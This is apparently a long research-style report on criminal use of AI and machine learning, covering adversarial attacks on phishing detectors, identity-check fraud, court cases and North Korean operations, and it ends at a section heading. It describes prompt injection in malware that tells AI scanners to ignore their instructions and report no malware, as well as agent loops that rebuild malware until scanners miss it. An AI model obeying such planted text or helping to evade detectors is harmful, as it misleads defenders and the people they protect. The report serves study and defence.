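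Models and the agents built on them then improved quickly. Google subtitled the September 2026 edition of its threat report "From Prompting to Autonomy", and in the title of the November edition it announced that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Forum evidence from before 2026 can't rule out a change that year, and the Cambridge team has read too few of the newer threads to show whether the forums have changed too.

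The two sources also cover different people. The forums are full of beginners and small traders, while Anthropic picked its most striking cases from all the users of a leading model. A few dozen such cases can show that something is possible but not that it is common, and Anthropic doesn't say how many criminals tried similar things and failed. The Cambodian networks OpenAI described suggest that plenty of organised criminals still use AI mainly to translate and write messages.

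Anthropic's cases are also a poor test of whether unskilled people can carry out advanced attacks. GTG-50020 had broken into companies before it turned to the AI industry. A Chinese espionage group that found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month included two students of computer and communication engineering, one of whom had interned at a security company. A suspected Russian state group that automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it was already skilled. AI seems to have given these people extra labour more than new knowledge. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique.

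The young man in Addis Ababa left most of the technical work to the models. His case is better evidence for Anthropic's claim, and it doesn't depend on an AI company's account. But he is one person, and he may have been unusually persistent or lucky.

The companies have commercial reasons to publish some findings and not others. A report about dangerous attackers makes a model look powerful and its maker look vigilant. On the day of its November report, Google also published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which promotes a Gemini-based security product as an answer to autonomous attacks. OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at its flattering estimate that ChatGPT identifies more scams than it assists. Embarrassing details are probably the most reliable parts of a disclosure. Anthropic, for example, gains little by admitting that Claude exchanged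 2.36 million messages for a fraudulent dating business.

People with some hacking skill can probably attack far more victims in 2026 than they could a year earlier, and a few people with little hacking skill can do serious damage. There is no good evidence yet that this has changed the typical criminal's work. Attackers who use Claude to do the work of a team don't gain machine-learning skill by doing so, and they have less reason than before to develop it.

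### Models that criminals run themselves

A fraudster who runs an uncensored model on his own computer sends nothing to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Haotian's face-swapping software would not appear in their logs either. The companies therefore see rungs one and two very well but almost nothing of the higher rungs. Criminals may have fine-tuned models even though none appear in the companies' criminal cases.

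AI companies occasionally learn about systems that people build themselves, because the builders often ask a chatbot for help. A consultant who probably worked with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to design a phone-surveillance platform that runs on local models. Anthropic could stop the design work by banning the account, but it could not stop the platform from running. A small team of freelancers in Russia used Claude while building software for a drone swarm, and Anthropic learned that they had rented a graphics processor and trained an image classifier on footage from Ukraine. That puts them on rung four or five, depending on whether they started from an existing model.

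None of the criminal cases includes anything similar, but this is only weak evidence that gangs aren't training models. If many were, some would probably have asked Claude or ChatGPT to fix their training scripts, and a company looking for novel cases would have wanted to publish that. However, someone who asks for such help looks like any other student or programmer, and a careful criminal could ask an open-weight model instead.

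## Attacks on identity checks and fraud detectors

Banks, email providers and security companies use machine learning to stop criminals. Some models compare a new customer's face with a passport photograph, and others detect phishing pages, which are fake web pages built to steal passwords. Researchers have shown for more than a decade that small, calculated changes to an input can fool models like these. To make such changes, a gang would need some mathematical skill or the ability to use tools written by people who have it. Investigators have not yet shown that any gang does this. The methods they have documented are cruder, and some avoid the model altogether.

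### What an adversarial example is

Let x be an input, such as a picture stored as a list of numbers, and let f(x) be the classifier's answer. An adversarial example is an altered input, x + d, that meets two conditions:

‖d‖ ≤ e and f(x + d) ≠ f(x)

The first condition caps the size of the change, ‖d‖, at e, which researchers usually set low enough that a person wouldn't notice the change. The second requires the classifier's answer to change.

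Such small changes work because they add up. Imagine a detector that multiplies each of a picture's 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and labels the page as phishing if the total is above zero. A phishing page scores 1.5. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, lowering the pixels with positive weights and raising the others. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the detector labels the page as safe. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.02.

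The attacker therefore needs to know whether to raise or lower the value of each pixel. The gradient, a list of how quickly the score rises or falls as each pixel changes, shows this. In the example, the gradient is just the list of weights. For a neural network, a computer can calculate it much as it does during training. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction the gradient indicates, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the answer changes.

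Calculating a gradient normally requires the model's weights, which a bank doesn't publish. An attacker can use a similar model instead, and inputs that fool it sometimes fool the target too. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, found that logos altered to fool one phishing detector could fool others.

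The alternative is trial and error, guided by the real detector's answers. In the example above, measuring the effect of each pixel separately would take 10,000 attempts for a single step, and would work only if the detector revealed its score. Researchers have methods that need fewer attempts. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that used gradients to choose which bytes of a file to change, but acknowledges that a criminal might instead try random changes and keep the best ones.

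*Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) explains that a calculated change to the numbers inside a detector is useful to criminals only if they can build a file that produces those numbers. This is easy enough for a picture, but a malicious program still has to run after it is altered.

### What phishers do to a working detector

Practitioners have long doubted that criminals go to this much trouble. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) urged researchers to start from what attackers do, and gave the example of spammers who misspell the words that filters look for. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), is the best-known statement of the gap between research and practice. The team included people from Meta and Norton, and the idea came from a seminar where participants from industry kept saying that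 real attackers guess.

The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from the deep-learning phishing detector it used to protect its customers. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand.

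Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The team looked closely at a small number of the others and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. Phishers had blurred or stretched logos, changed the style of company names and added background patterns. Apruzzese and colleagues write that people have known these techniques for decades.

Some of these pages would count as adversarial examples under a generous limit e, but they showed no sign that anyone had calculated a gradient. On whether real attackers calculate gradients, the team wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Even careful inspection of a picture can't settle the question, because the picture doesn't show how someone chose the changes to it.

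In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) call the 9,000 pages false negatives, meaning pages that the detector missed. But according to the original team's slides, the detector was uncertain about these pages and passed them to human experts, so they are also not 9,000 successful attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues attribute the phishers' choices to cost. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts but were the last to submit. The third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages rather than an algorithm. A criminal who is paid for results might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, because 288 more attempts may cost less than the extra time.

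Trial and error is also harder against a real company than in a contest. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, and the first ones existed largely to block mass attempts. The layers combined machine learning with other methods, and spammers didn't see the result immediately. A spammer whose post disappeared might not know which layer had caught it, or whether a model had been involved.

Academic research paid little attention to these costs. The team found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 from the four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only three of the 88 gave a cost in money.

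Public lists of "real-world" attacks don't supply the missing evidence of criminal use either. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, most from a catalogue kept by MITRE, and pointed out that academics had carried out some of them without any malicious purpose. A listed attack that succeeded against a company's live system may therefore have been an experiment rather than a crime.

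### Later field studies

A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a detector. Yuan and colleagues tested this with 470 people. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw evasive ones, in both cases mixed with genuine pages. The evasive pages included 28 of the 100 that the earlier team collected from real phishers.

People spotted the real phishers' evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Of the four kinds of evasive page that the researchers made themselves, three deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did, and only the kind with added typing errors was clearly more noticeable. The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so a distracted victim would probably notice less. Still, the results suggest that the phishers made their pages less convincing in order to get past the detector, which someone with a more precise method might have avoided.

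Ji and colleagues ran the largest later study. They collected phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023 and tested seven detectors from the research literature, most of them on 451,514 pages. Six of the detectors missed an average of 38.62% of the 312,355 pages that imitated brands the detectors covered.

The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and found phishers removing logos or login forms, recolouring logos, and putting a brand name in capitals. They identified 13 kinds of visible change. The researchers also tested imperceptible, calculated changes, but they made these changes themselves.

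Many of the misses involved no evasion. One detector, Phishpedia, missed some pages because companies had redesigned their logos. When the researchers added newer logos to the detectors' reference lists, the share of pages it caught rose from 74% to 88%. Haotian's face-swapping software may have fooled the Xception detector for a similar reason. An investigator who assumed that every failure was an attack would greatly overestimate criminals' skill.

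Phishers can also evade filters that examine web pages by sending emails with no web content. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied 5,181 malicious emails that employees of five companies reported between January and October 2024. All of them had passed through commercial filters. Nearly half contained no link or other web content, and some of these were plain messages that demanded payment of a fake bill.

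Another 1,551 emails led to active phishing pages. Some pages used cloaking, showing harmless content to a security company's software and the fake login form only to a likely victim. Other emails put the link in a QR code so the employee would open it on a personal phone, outside the company's defences. Half of the web domains were at least 24 days old when the emails arrived, probably because filters are more likely to flag new ones.

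Cloaking a page takes planning and a good understanding of how companies filter email, but no machine learning. It also has an advantage over an adversarial example, because one cloaked page can defeat many detectors. *PhishLang* (2024) also argues that phishers in general don't target particular models and prefer changes that work across detection systems.

Boulila and colleagues could study only emails that an employee had noticed and reported, so their sample may be missing the most convincing ones and any that used a more sophisticated method. But the three field studies covered different defences over several years, and the phishing they describe is fairly consistent.

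### Fooling a remote identity check

Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges now verify new customers' identities remotely. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video. Software compares the two faces and tries to determine whether a living person is in front of the camera (liveness detection).

In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera something false, such as a printed photograph, another screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces the camera's picture with false video before the software receives it. Because the fraudster doesn't put anything in front of the lens, there is no screen glare or paper edge for the software to detect.

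The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes criminals combining stolen or AI-generated documents, matching face-swapped video, and injection. Criminals can buy the machine learning this requires. A fraudster who runs a downloaded face-swapping model is on rung three of the capability ladder, and one who pays somebody else to make the video may not be on the ladder. Neither needs to know how the bank's detector works, because the video only has to look real. An adversarial example, by contrast, exploits a particular model's errors.

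The best public measurements of these checks come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tests commercial systems at a laboratory in Maryland. In its first round of liveness tests, described in Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*, 661 volunteers took selfies on phones chosen by the suppliers, and testers tried presentation attacks, such as showing the camera a printout or a screen. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, four systems stopped every attack. One system misclassified 88% of the screen and printout attacks, but the median error rate was 2%.

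In another round of testing in 2025, DHS tested six active systems, which ask the customer to do something such as turn their head, and twelve passive ones, which judge the picture alone. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that the best performer, an active system, accepted none of the attacks. Such a system may still be beatable, because even if a tester makes 300 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could be about 1%.

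The systems that check documents did much worse. DHS tested seven of them in 2025, using real documents from Maryland and California and a set of forgeries. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that several were highly ineffective and none were robust. Only one met the target for rejecting forgeries, and a different one met the target for accepting real documents. A bank with an excellent face check may therefore be comparing a real person's face with a forged document.

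These liveness tests covered presentation attacks, so they don't measure how often injection attacks succeed. Most figures on injection come from companies that sell protection against it. iProov's *2026 Threat Intelligence* (2026) reports that injection attacks on Apple's iOS rose by 1,151% between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. However, iProov's summary gives no starting number, and a rise from 2 attacks to 25 would produce nearly the same percentage.

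Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin (2025), who work for another supplier, the identity-checking company Sumsub, write that identity fraud is declining in volume worldwide while the attacks become more complex. Both companies could be right, because injection could grow quickly from a low level while simpler fraud shrinks. Neither claim shows how many fraudulent accounts banks open.

### When the victim passes the check

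The hotel-booking attackers whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 found a way to get verified accounts without deceiving the face check. They sent victims to a website that looked like a real company's identity-verification page. The site passed everything between the victim and the real company, so the victim completed a genuine check with their own face and documents. The attackers copied the documents in transit and took over the verified session, which they used from their own computers.

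The company's software was right about everything it checked. The document was genuine, the face matched it, and a living person was in front of the camera. A liveness system that scored 0% in the DHS tests would presumably have correctly accepted this person too. The deception was about who was using the session, which a face-matching model doesn't check.

To pass the check, the group needed web programming and a convincing pretext, but not face-swapping or any other model. It also ran an automated system for opening accounts and bought CAPTCHA-solving from a commercial service. The group was experienced and used AI agents heavily in its other attacks, so its choice is evidence that a synthetic person is unnecessary when relaying a real one works.

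Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts the group obtained this way. A relay needs a new victim for each identity, so it is probably better suited to taking over real people's accounts than to creating thousands of invented customers.

### Text written for AI scanners

Security companies increasingly use language models to read suspicious files and emails. Criminals can also attack these models through prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in the material a model examines and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

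In June 2025 the security company Check Point described an early case of malware containing instructions aimed at AI models. Somebody had uploaded the unfinished program to a public scanning site. It included a passage directing any AI model that read the code to disregard its own instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the program on two OpenAI models, and neither followed the added instructions. The passage was in plain English, so writing it took no knowledge of how the models worked.

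Criminals have had more success using prompt injection to steal credentials than to get a false verdict from a scanner. GTG-50020 used it to steal access keys from an AI company's testing system. Anthropic also saw several other attackers use it to steal keys from businesses that resell access to models through LiteLLM. The successful cases may involve systems like these because an attacker can get much more from a system that holds passwords and can run commands than from a scanner that only returns a verdict.

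Email filters have an older version of this problem. Boulila and colleagues list padding among the known ways of misleading them, in which the sender adds harmless text, such as a long newsletter, so that the suspicious part makes up less of the message. Spammers also shift the balance of evidence by misspelling suspicious words, which hides suspicious text instead of adding harmless text. All the emails in their study had passed the filters, but that doesn't prove that padding got any of them through.

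Prompt injection can satisfy the formal definition of an adversarial example, because adding a short piece of text changes the model's answer. Researchers also use gradients to find text strings that have this effect, often ones that are meaningless to a person. The criminal cases instead involve ordinary instructions, which are closer to lying to a gullible employee than to calculating changes to an image's pixels.

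### Malware that agents rebuild until it passes

The most systematic attack on detectors in Anthropic's records comes from GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that public reporting has linked to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. It spied on Ukrainian and other European government bodies and on makers of drone parts. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If a product had, the agents changed the malware, rebuilt it and checked again until no product detected it. The group then used the new version.

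A person stepped in mainly to improve the agents' written instructions, so the work that used to take a programmer days after each detection could continue without one. Anthropic writes that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past detections faster than defenders can produce them. It doesn't say how many rebuilds a typical success took, or how long each version stayed hidden.

This is trial and error against a detector, similar in structure to the research methods that work without gradients. The detector shows only whether it has flagged the input, and the attacker changes the input until that result flips. But the agents had no limit e to respect, because the new program could look completely different as long as it worked. They also chose their changes using general knowledge of programming rather than by estimating which direction would lower a score. GTG-20006 could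 do all of this on rung two, with software built around Claude.

The state group had an automated loop for beating the scanner, but it also interfered with the scanner from outside. Some of its malware stopped the victim's computer from receiving security updates that could have helped the scanner recognise it later.

For years, criminals have tested malware against many antivirus products and changed it by hand before release. They also have the parts needed to automate this. GTG-50020 ran agents that tested ways into a website, rechecked what they found and moved on to the next target, although the agents were not trying to get malware past a scanner.

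No well-documented case shows a criminal group automating the whole cycle of detection and rebuilding, but it would be unwise to assume that none does. The cycle needs a coding agent, a scanner and a test that the program still works, and a competent malware developer can get all three. The developer would also have little reason to advertise the system, because wide use would give security companies more examples to learn from.

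### Whether any gang has attacked a model mathematically

The public record contains no confirmed case of a criminal group calculating adversarial examples, either with gradients or with the kind of systematic search researchers use. *Motivating the Rules* could describe spammers' misspellings as an attack on machine learning, and by that broader definition criminals have been attacking models for decades.

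*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that looks for intruders on a network, notes that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it shows that researchers were still repeating their finding in 2026 but adds no new investigation.

The lack of evidence is fairly convincing for ordinary phishing, because several teams have examined large numbers of pages and emails that got past defences. It is much less convincing for identity checks, because banks and their suppliers rarely publish the attempts that succeeded. An attacker who calculated the changes on a similar model would also be harder to notice, because they would send very few suspicious requests to the real one.

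Such an attack wouldn't require exceptional skill. Free software can already do the calculations, and a programmer who can run an open-weight detector (rung three) could probably learn to use it. Apruzzese and colleagues quote a practitioner who says the engineering is the expensive part, not the calculation, because a criminal needs a tool that produces many different attacks with no common pattern for defenders to find. In 2023 that expense was a good reason to expect criminals not to bother, but it is a weaker reason now that coding agents have made engineering much cheaper.

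## What courts and police have established

Criminals have trained their own models to get past at least one kind of online check, the CAPTCHA. Websites use this test, often a picture of distorted letters, to make sure a visitor is a person. In 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT was released, police in China broke up a business that used machine learning to solve CAPTCHAs. Most of the offenders police and prosecutors have caught since then needed less skill.

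### The CAPTCHA business in Shaoxing

The Chinese case began in February 2017, when a resident surnamed Yu reported a fraud to police in Shaoxing, a city in Zhejiang province. Yu had paid just over 1,000 yuan after a fraudster using a friend's account asked for help with a bill. The police traced the trade in stolen passwords and arrested 193 people, according to *绍兴警方侦破首例利用AI犯罪案* (Wang, Cai and Lu, 2017), a report from a police press conference in the newspaper Legal Daily.

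The suspects formed a supply chain. Hackers stole lists of logins from websites and sold them in batches of 100,000. The buyers used software to try each login on other sites, because many people reuse their passwords. When a site showed a CAPTCHA, a platform called Kuai'a solved it. Fraudsters then bought the accounts whose logins worked.

A man surnamed Yang built Kuai'a, a platform for solving CAPTCHAs. According to the police, it was the largest such platform in China, made more than 13 million yuan (about $2 million) in a year, and solved 25.9 billion CAPTCHAs in the three months before they closed it. An officer said Yang's group had trained it with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The officer compared it to AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program.

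Reading the distorted letters in a CAPTCHA is a fairly simple machine-learning task. The program only has to pick one of a few dozen characters for each shape, and it learns to do so from pictures labeled with the right answers. Students have long built similar programs to read handwritten digits. A CAPTCHA-solving program doesn't have to be very accurate, either. If it gets 90% of characters right, it will solve about 66% of four-character CAPTCHAs, and the website usually offers another one after a failure.

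The number of CAPTCHAs Kuai'a handled is better evidence of machine learning than the officer's description. The platform handled about 3,300 a second. If a person takes ten seconds to type an answer, Yang would have needed 33,000 people typing at all times, but the police counted two suspects at the platform. Even if the police figure for the volume is ten times too high, people could hardly have done the work by hand.

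Yang was therefore probably on rung five of the capability ladder (training one's own model), although the model may have been small. This conclusion relies on police statements that a defence lawyer had not yet had a chance to contest. Hardly anyone else in the chain needed such skill. Of the 193 suspects, 159 belonged to the 28 fraud gangs at the end of the chain, who could buy working accounts without knowing that a neural network had helped to open them.

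### Greasy Opal

A developer in the Czech Republic seems to have sold CAPTCHA-solving software since at least 2008, according to the security company Arkose Labs, which calls the developer Greasy Opal. Arkose Labs' *Greasy Opal's CAPTCHA solver still serving cybercrime after 16 years* lists prices starting at $70 plus $10 a month. One customer was Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created 750 million fake Microsoft accounts.

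Arkose's researchers say that Greasy Opal trained its models on large image collections and updates them to handle new kinds of CAPTCHA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Newly Discovered Group Offers CAPTCHA-Solving Services to Cybercriminals* adds that Greasy Opal used crowd-sourced labelling, in which many people each supply the right answers for some of the training images. If this is correct, Greasy Opal has kept up rung-five work for years, which is harder than training a model once because every new type of puzzle needs new examples.

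However, this account comes from a security company, not a court. Arkose Labs sells protection against automated attacks and first noticed Greasy Opal's tools when criminals used them against its customers. The company was well placed to see what the tools could do, but it also had a commercial reason to make them sound formidable. An attack on a customer's website shows that something solved the puzzle, but not who trained the model.

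Arkose Labs' estimates of the business are also hard to reconcile. Arkose puts Greasy Opal's 2023 revenue at $1.7 million or more. At the lowest first-year price of $190, that would take almost 9,000 customers, but Arkose estimates that hundreds of attackers use the software. Perhaps most of these attackers bought much more expensive packages, or attackers are only a small part of the customer base.

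Some CAPTCHA-solving services don't use machine learning. Trend Micro's *Abusing Web Services Using Automated CAPTCHA-Breaking Services and Residential Proxies* describes several that pass the puzzles to human workers, and the customer's software gets the same result either way. If a gang paid for CAPTCHA-solving, as the hotel-booking attackers in Anthropic's records did, an investigator can't conclude from this that anyone trained a model, let alone that the gang did.

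### A cheat program with hired programmers

Criminals can also buy custom software without joining forces with its developers. In May 2024, a court in Yingtan, in China's Jiangxi province, convicted a man surnamed Wang of supplying tools for illegally controlling computer systems. Wang had sold an "AI cheat" that aimed and fired automatically in shooting games. The court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for five years, and fined him.

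Wang recruited several people to write the software rather than writing it himself, then used online platforms to find sales agents. The business brought in about 6.29 million yuan. About a fifth of that went to two of the programmers, one of whom received more than 840,000 yuan and the other more than 420,000.

An expert who examined the cheat for the court found that it captured the game's on-screen image without permission and altered the commands from the player's mouse. Programs like this usually rely on an object detector, a model that finds certain kinds of object in an image. Free detectors can already recognise people, but they would probably identify a particular game's characters better after fine-tuning, so the programmers may have been on rung three or four. Wang was a salesman and manager, and the court's findings don't place him on any rung.

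### OnlyFake and its "neural networks"

The American case against the fake-document site OnlyFake shows that a site's advertising may have little to do with the technology it uses. 404 Media's *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* made OnlyFake famous in February 2024. For $15, the site produced a realistic photograph of a passport or driving licence that appeared to be lying on a carpet or a table. Its owner, who called himself John Wick, said that "neural networks" and "generators" could make up to 20,000 documents a day.

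A reporter used a fake British passport from OnlyFake to pass the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. But according to PetaPixel's *‘OnlyFake’ is Pumping Out Hyper-Realistic Fake IDs, Photos Included* (2024), 404 Media couldn't verify that AI had made the documents and suspected that the backgrounds were ordinary photographs.

Resistant AI, a company that sells software for detecting forged documents, concluded that OnlyFake was mostly an automated version of Photoshop. Its report *The truth about OnlyFake and generative AI fraud* describes a stack of templates, with separate layers for the card, the hologram, the signature, the portrait and the text. AI may have produced the portraits and signatures. The company's *Chasing OnlyFake* describes forum threads about OnlyFake from the first half of 2021, before good image generators were widely available.

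The owner, a Ukrainian named Yuriy Nazarenko, gave Cox (2026) much the same account in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, after his release from prison. He started by editing passports by hand, pixel by pixel, and a good one could take a week. He made templates to save time, then built a website that filled them in with each customer's details. He added generative AI only after it became mainstream.

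Romania extradited Nazarenko to the United States in September 2025. In February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. In June, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*, a judge in Manhattan sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail.

Prosecutors said that customers used the site to generate at least about 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*). At the rate Nazarenko had advertised, 20,000 a day, that would have taken half a day. The true total is probably higher, since $1.2 million would buy 80,000 documents at $15 each, but even that many would have taken only four days.

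Prosecutors didn't mention AI in their announcement, although Law360 called the site "artificial intelligence-driven". Filling in templates requires no machine learning, so most of OnlyFake doesn't belong on the ladder. The generated parts would put Nazarenko on rung two or three, depending on whether he ran the image model himself. His rarer skill was forgery. He knew in detail what dozens of countries' documents looked like, and he could program well enough to use that knowledge to sell thousands of fakes.

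### Faces that opened other people's accounts

Chinese courts have also jailed people who used AI-generated face videos to get into other people's accounts. The sums were often small. A man in Nanjing bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to pass a financial platform's face check. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), he got into 23 accounts and stole 15,996 yuan. He received four and a half years in prison.

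A court in Changsha jailed a university student surnamed Wu for stealing more than 50,000 yuan from bank cards in four months, Chinese state television reported in August 2026 (Asia Business Daily, *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*). Wu had bought his software from an illegal website, according to Internet Info Agency's *College Student Sentenced for Illegally Buying AI Tech to Steal $7,000* (2026). The software turned a still photograph into a moving face that could pass a bank's check. Wu advertised on a chat platform, and fraud groups sent him orders along with the victims' details.

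The fraud groups had therefore outsourced the machine learning to Wu, a student, who had bought it from someone else. Wu was on rung three of the ladder at most, and his customers may not have reached the first rung.

Police in Hangzhou arrested four people who had made videos from still photographs, broken into accounts on major platforms and sold personal data to fraud syndicates. The four earned about 200,000 yuan, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 806*. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* reports that courts in Guangzhou have convicted people who supplied personal information for fake face-recognition videos. Nothing in either case suggests that the offenders trained their own models.

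China's Ministry of Public Security announced in August 2023 that police had solved 79 face-swapping cases and arrested 515 suspects. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), who work for the Beijing police and are well placed to know what officers found, repeat these figures in *Research on artificial intelligence crime and China's countermeasures*. The average of 6.5 suspects per case suggests organised groups rather than lone hobbyists, but it doesn't show how they divided the work. One person in each group could have run the software while the others bought data and moved money, or all of them could have relied on a supplier like Wu's.

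### The graduates in Hong Kong

In 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people, on charges that included conspiracy to defraud, over a romance scam that had allegedly taken HK$360 million (about $46 million) from men in several parts of Asia. The syndicate had rented a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit and used face-swapping to make its staff look like attractive women on video calls. Yeung, reporting for CNN, wrote that the suspects were aged 21 to 34 and mostly well educated. Many of the recruits had studied digital media or technology.

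Police alleged that the syndicate had recruited six of the suspects, all university graduates, to set up fake trading platforms where victims thought they were investing in cryptocurrency, according to The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech*. The South China Morning Post also quoted a senior officer who said that digital media graduates had helped to build a platform. This work takes skill in design and web programming, not machine learning, so the recruitment doesn't show that the syndicate hired people to develop its face-swapping software.

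The police did not publicly identify who made the face-swapping software. If the syndicate ran the software on its own computers, as Haotian's customers do, the syndicate was on rung three. Its digital media graduates could perhaps have learned to do more, but their degrees are weak evidence of that.

A second Hong Kong syndicate used deepfakes and photographs of attractive people taken from the internet to defraud victims in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. Police arrested 31 people and put the proceeds at more than HK$34 million, according to Ma in *Hong Kong police arrest 31 over deepfakes used to scam victims*. The first syndicate had allegedly taken more than ten times as much with slightly fewer people. The two may have operated for different lengths of time, but the gap suggests that a romance scam's earnings depend on more than face-swapping.

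### Voice robots, a chatbot and image models

Chinese prosecutors have also dealt with a gang that used AI voice robots, programs that hold telephone conversations. Gao and colleagues report that it defrauded 1,437 people of about 35.86 million yuan (roughly 25,000 yuan each), far more than any of the face-login cases brought in. They don't say who made the robots, so the case isn't evidence for any particular rung. A gang could rent this kind of software, as companies do for sales calls, which would be rung two at most.

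Feng reports in *ChatGPT-aided ransomware in China results in four arrests* that Chinese police arrested four people who had developed ransomware with help from ChatGPT and attacked a company in Hangzhou. They demanded 20,000 Tether, a cryptocurrency, worth about $20,000 in total. Their use of machine learning is easier to place. It was on rung one, however good they were at programming.

Child abuse image offences provide some evidence that individuals can reach rung four. Research cited by Hughes and colleagues describes offenders who fine-tuned image models themselves, which suggests that a motivated person can do so without a large organisation. A man from Charlotte, North Carolina, received six and a half years in prison, but the U.S. Department of Justice said only that he had used an "AI platform", so his conviction is not evidence of fine-tuning.

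### What a conviction leaves open

Court cases can come years after the crimes they describe. Nazarenko was selling fake documents in 2021 and pleaded guilty in 2026. If a gang began fine-tuning models this year with the help of a coding agent, and its case took as long, a court might not hear about it until 2031. The lack of such cases today is therefore weak evidence about what gangs have learned to do since the models improved.

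Police also catch some people much more easily than others. Wu advertised his services on a chat platform, and Nazarenko promoted his site on forums for years. Suppliers have to be visible to find customers, which makes them easier to catch than an engineer who works for one syndicate. The people who reach court therefore probably include too many sellers and careless users, and too few employees whose work would be evidence of in-house capability. Police do sometimes catch capable people, such as Yang, but he ran the largest platform in the country, and its billions of requests were hard to hide.

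A conviction may not establish how the technology worked. Nazarenko's offence would have been the same if he had drawn every passport by hand. He pleaded guilty, so no trial tested the prosecutors' account of how OnlyFake worked. Defendants have little reason to dispute who trained a model when the answer won't change the verdict, although someone hoping for a lighter sentence might prefer to look less skilled.

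Police statements can also contain claims from companies that sell security products, so a claim by police authors isn't necessarily the result of a police investigation. Gao and colleagues, for example, write that deepfake fraud grew by 3,000% in 2023, a figure they take from a report by the Chinese security company Qi An Xin. They also state that AI-driven ransomware paralysed Tokyo's underground and traffic lights in May 2023. A shutdown on that scale would have been news around the world, so the claim needs much better support than a sentence in a policy paper.

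They also found that 214 of 1,071 categories of police case, or about 20%, could involve AI. A category counts if somebody might use AI in such a case, even if nobody ever has, so the figure is not the share of crimes that involve AI.

Investigators could establish how skilled a group was more often than they do. In the Yingtan case, an expert with access to source code worked out how the cheat read and changed the mouse's movements. With the detector's weights and the programmers' files, the same expert could have checked whether the programmers had trained the detector, fine-tuned it or downloaded it. The court didn't need to know this to decide the charge against Wang.

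## North Korea's fraud and theft operations

North Korea is the state most clearly engaged in fraud for revenue. Foreign police cannot conduct searches there, but outsiders still know a lot about how its operations work. AI companies have records of some operators' conversations with chatbots, security companies have copied files from North Korean hackers' servers, and American courts have convicted people who helped North Korean workers.

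### Salaries and stolen cryptocurrency

Some North Koreans take remote jobs at foreign companies and send the money home. They search companies' career pages for technical vacancies and apply with stolen or invented identities, according to Microsoft (2026). Some later steal the employer's data or extort money. Employers usually post a laptop to a new employee's home, so the workers rely on helpers in the West who keep the laptops running in "laptop farms" (Trend Micro). The workers log in from abroad and appear to be at the helper's address. The FBI thinks the business earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025).

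Other North Koreans steal cryptocurrency, and a single theft can bring in more than the remote workers earn in a year. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

BlueNoroff is the theft group whose use of AI is best documented. Arctic Wolf's *BlueNoroff Uses ClickFix, Fileless PowerShell, and AI-Generated Fake Zoom Meetings* describes it as part of the Lazarus Group, under North Korea's military intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau. In 2016 BlueNoroff tried to steal $951 million from Bangladesh's central bank and got $81 million. It has since moved to stealing cryptocurrency.

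Each security company uses its own names for these groups. Microsoft calls BlueNoroff Sapphire Sleet, and Google tracks an overlapping group as UNC1069. Several reports of North Koreans using AI may therefore describe the same few people.

### Workers who depended on Claude

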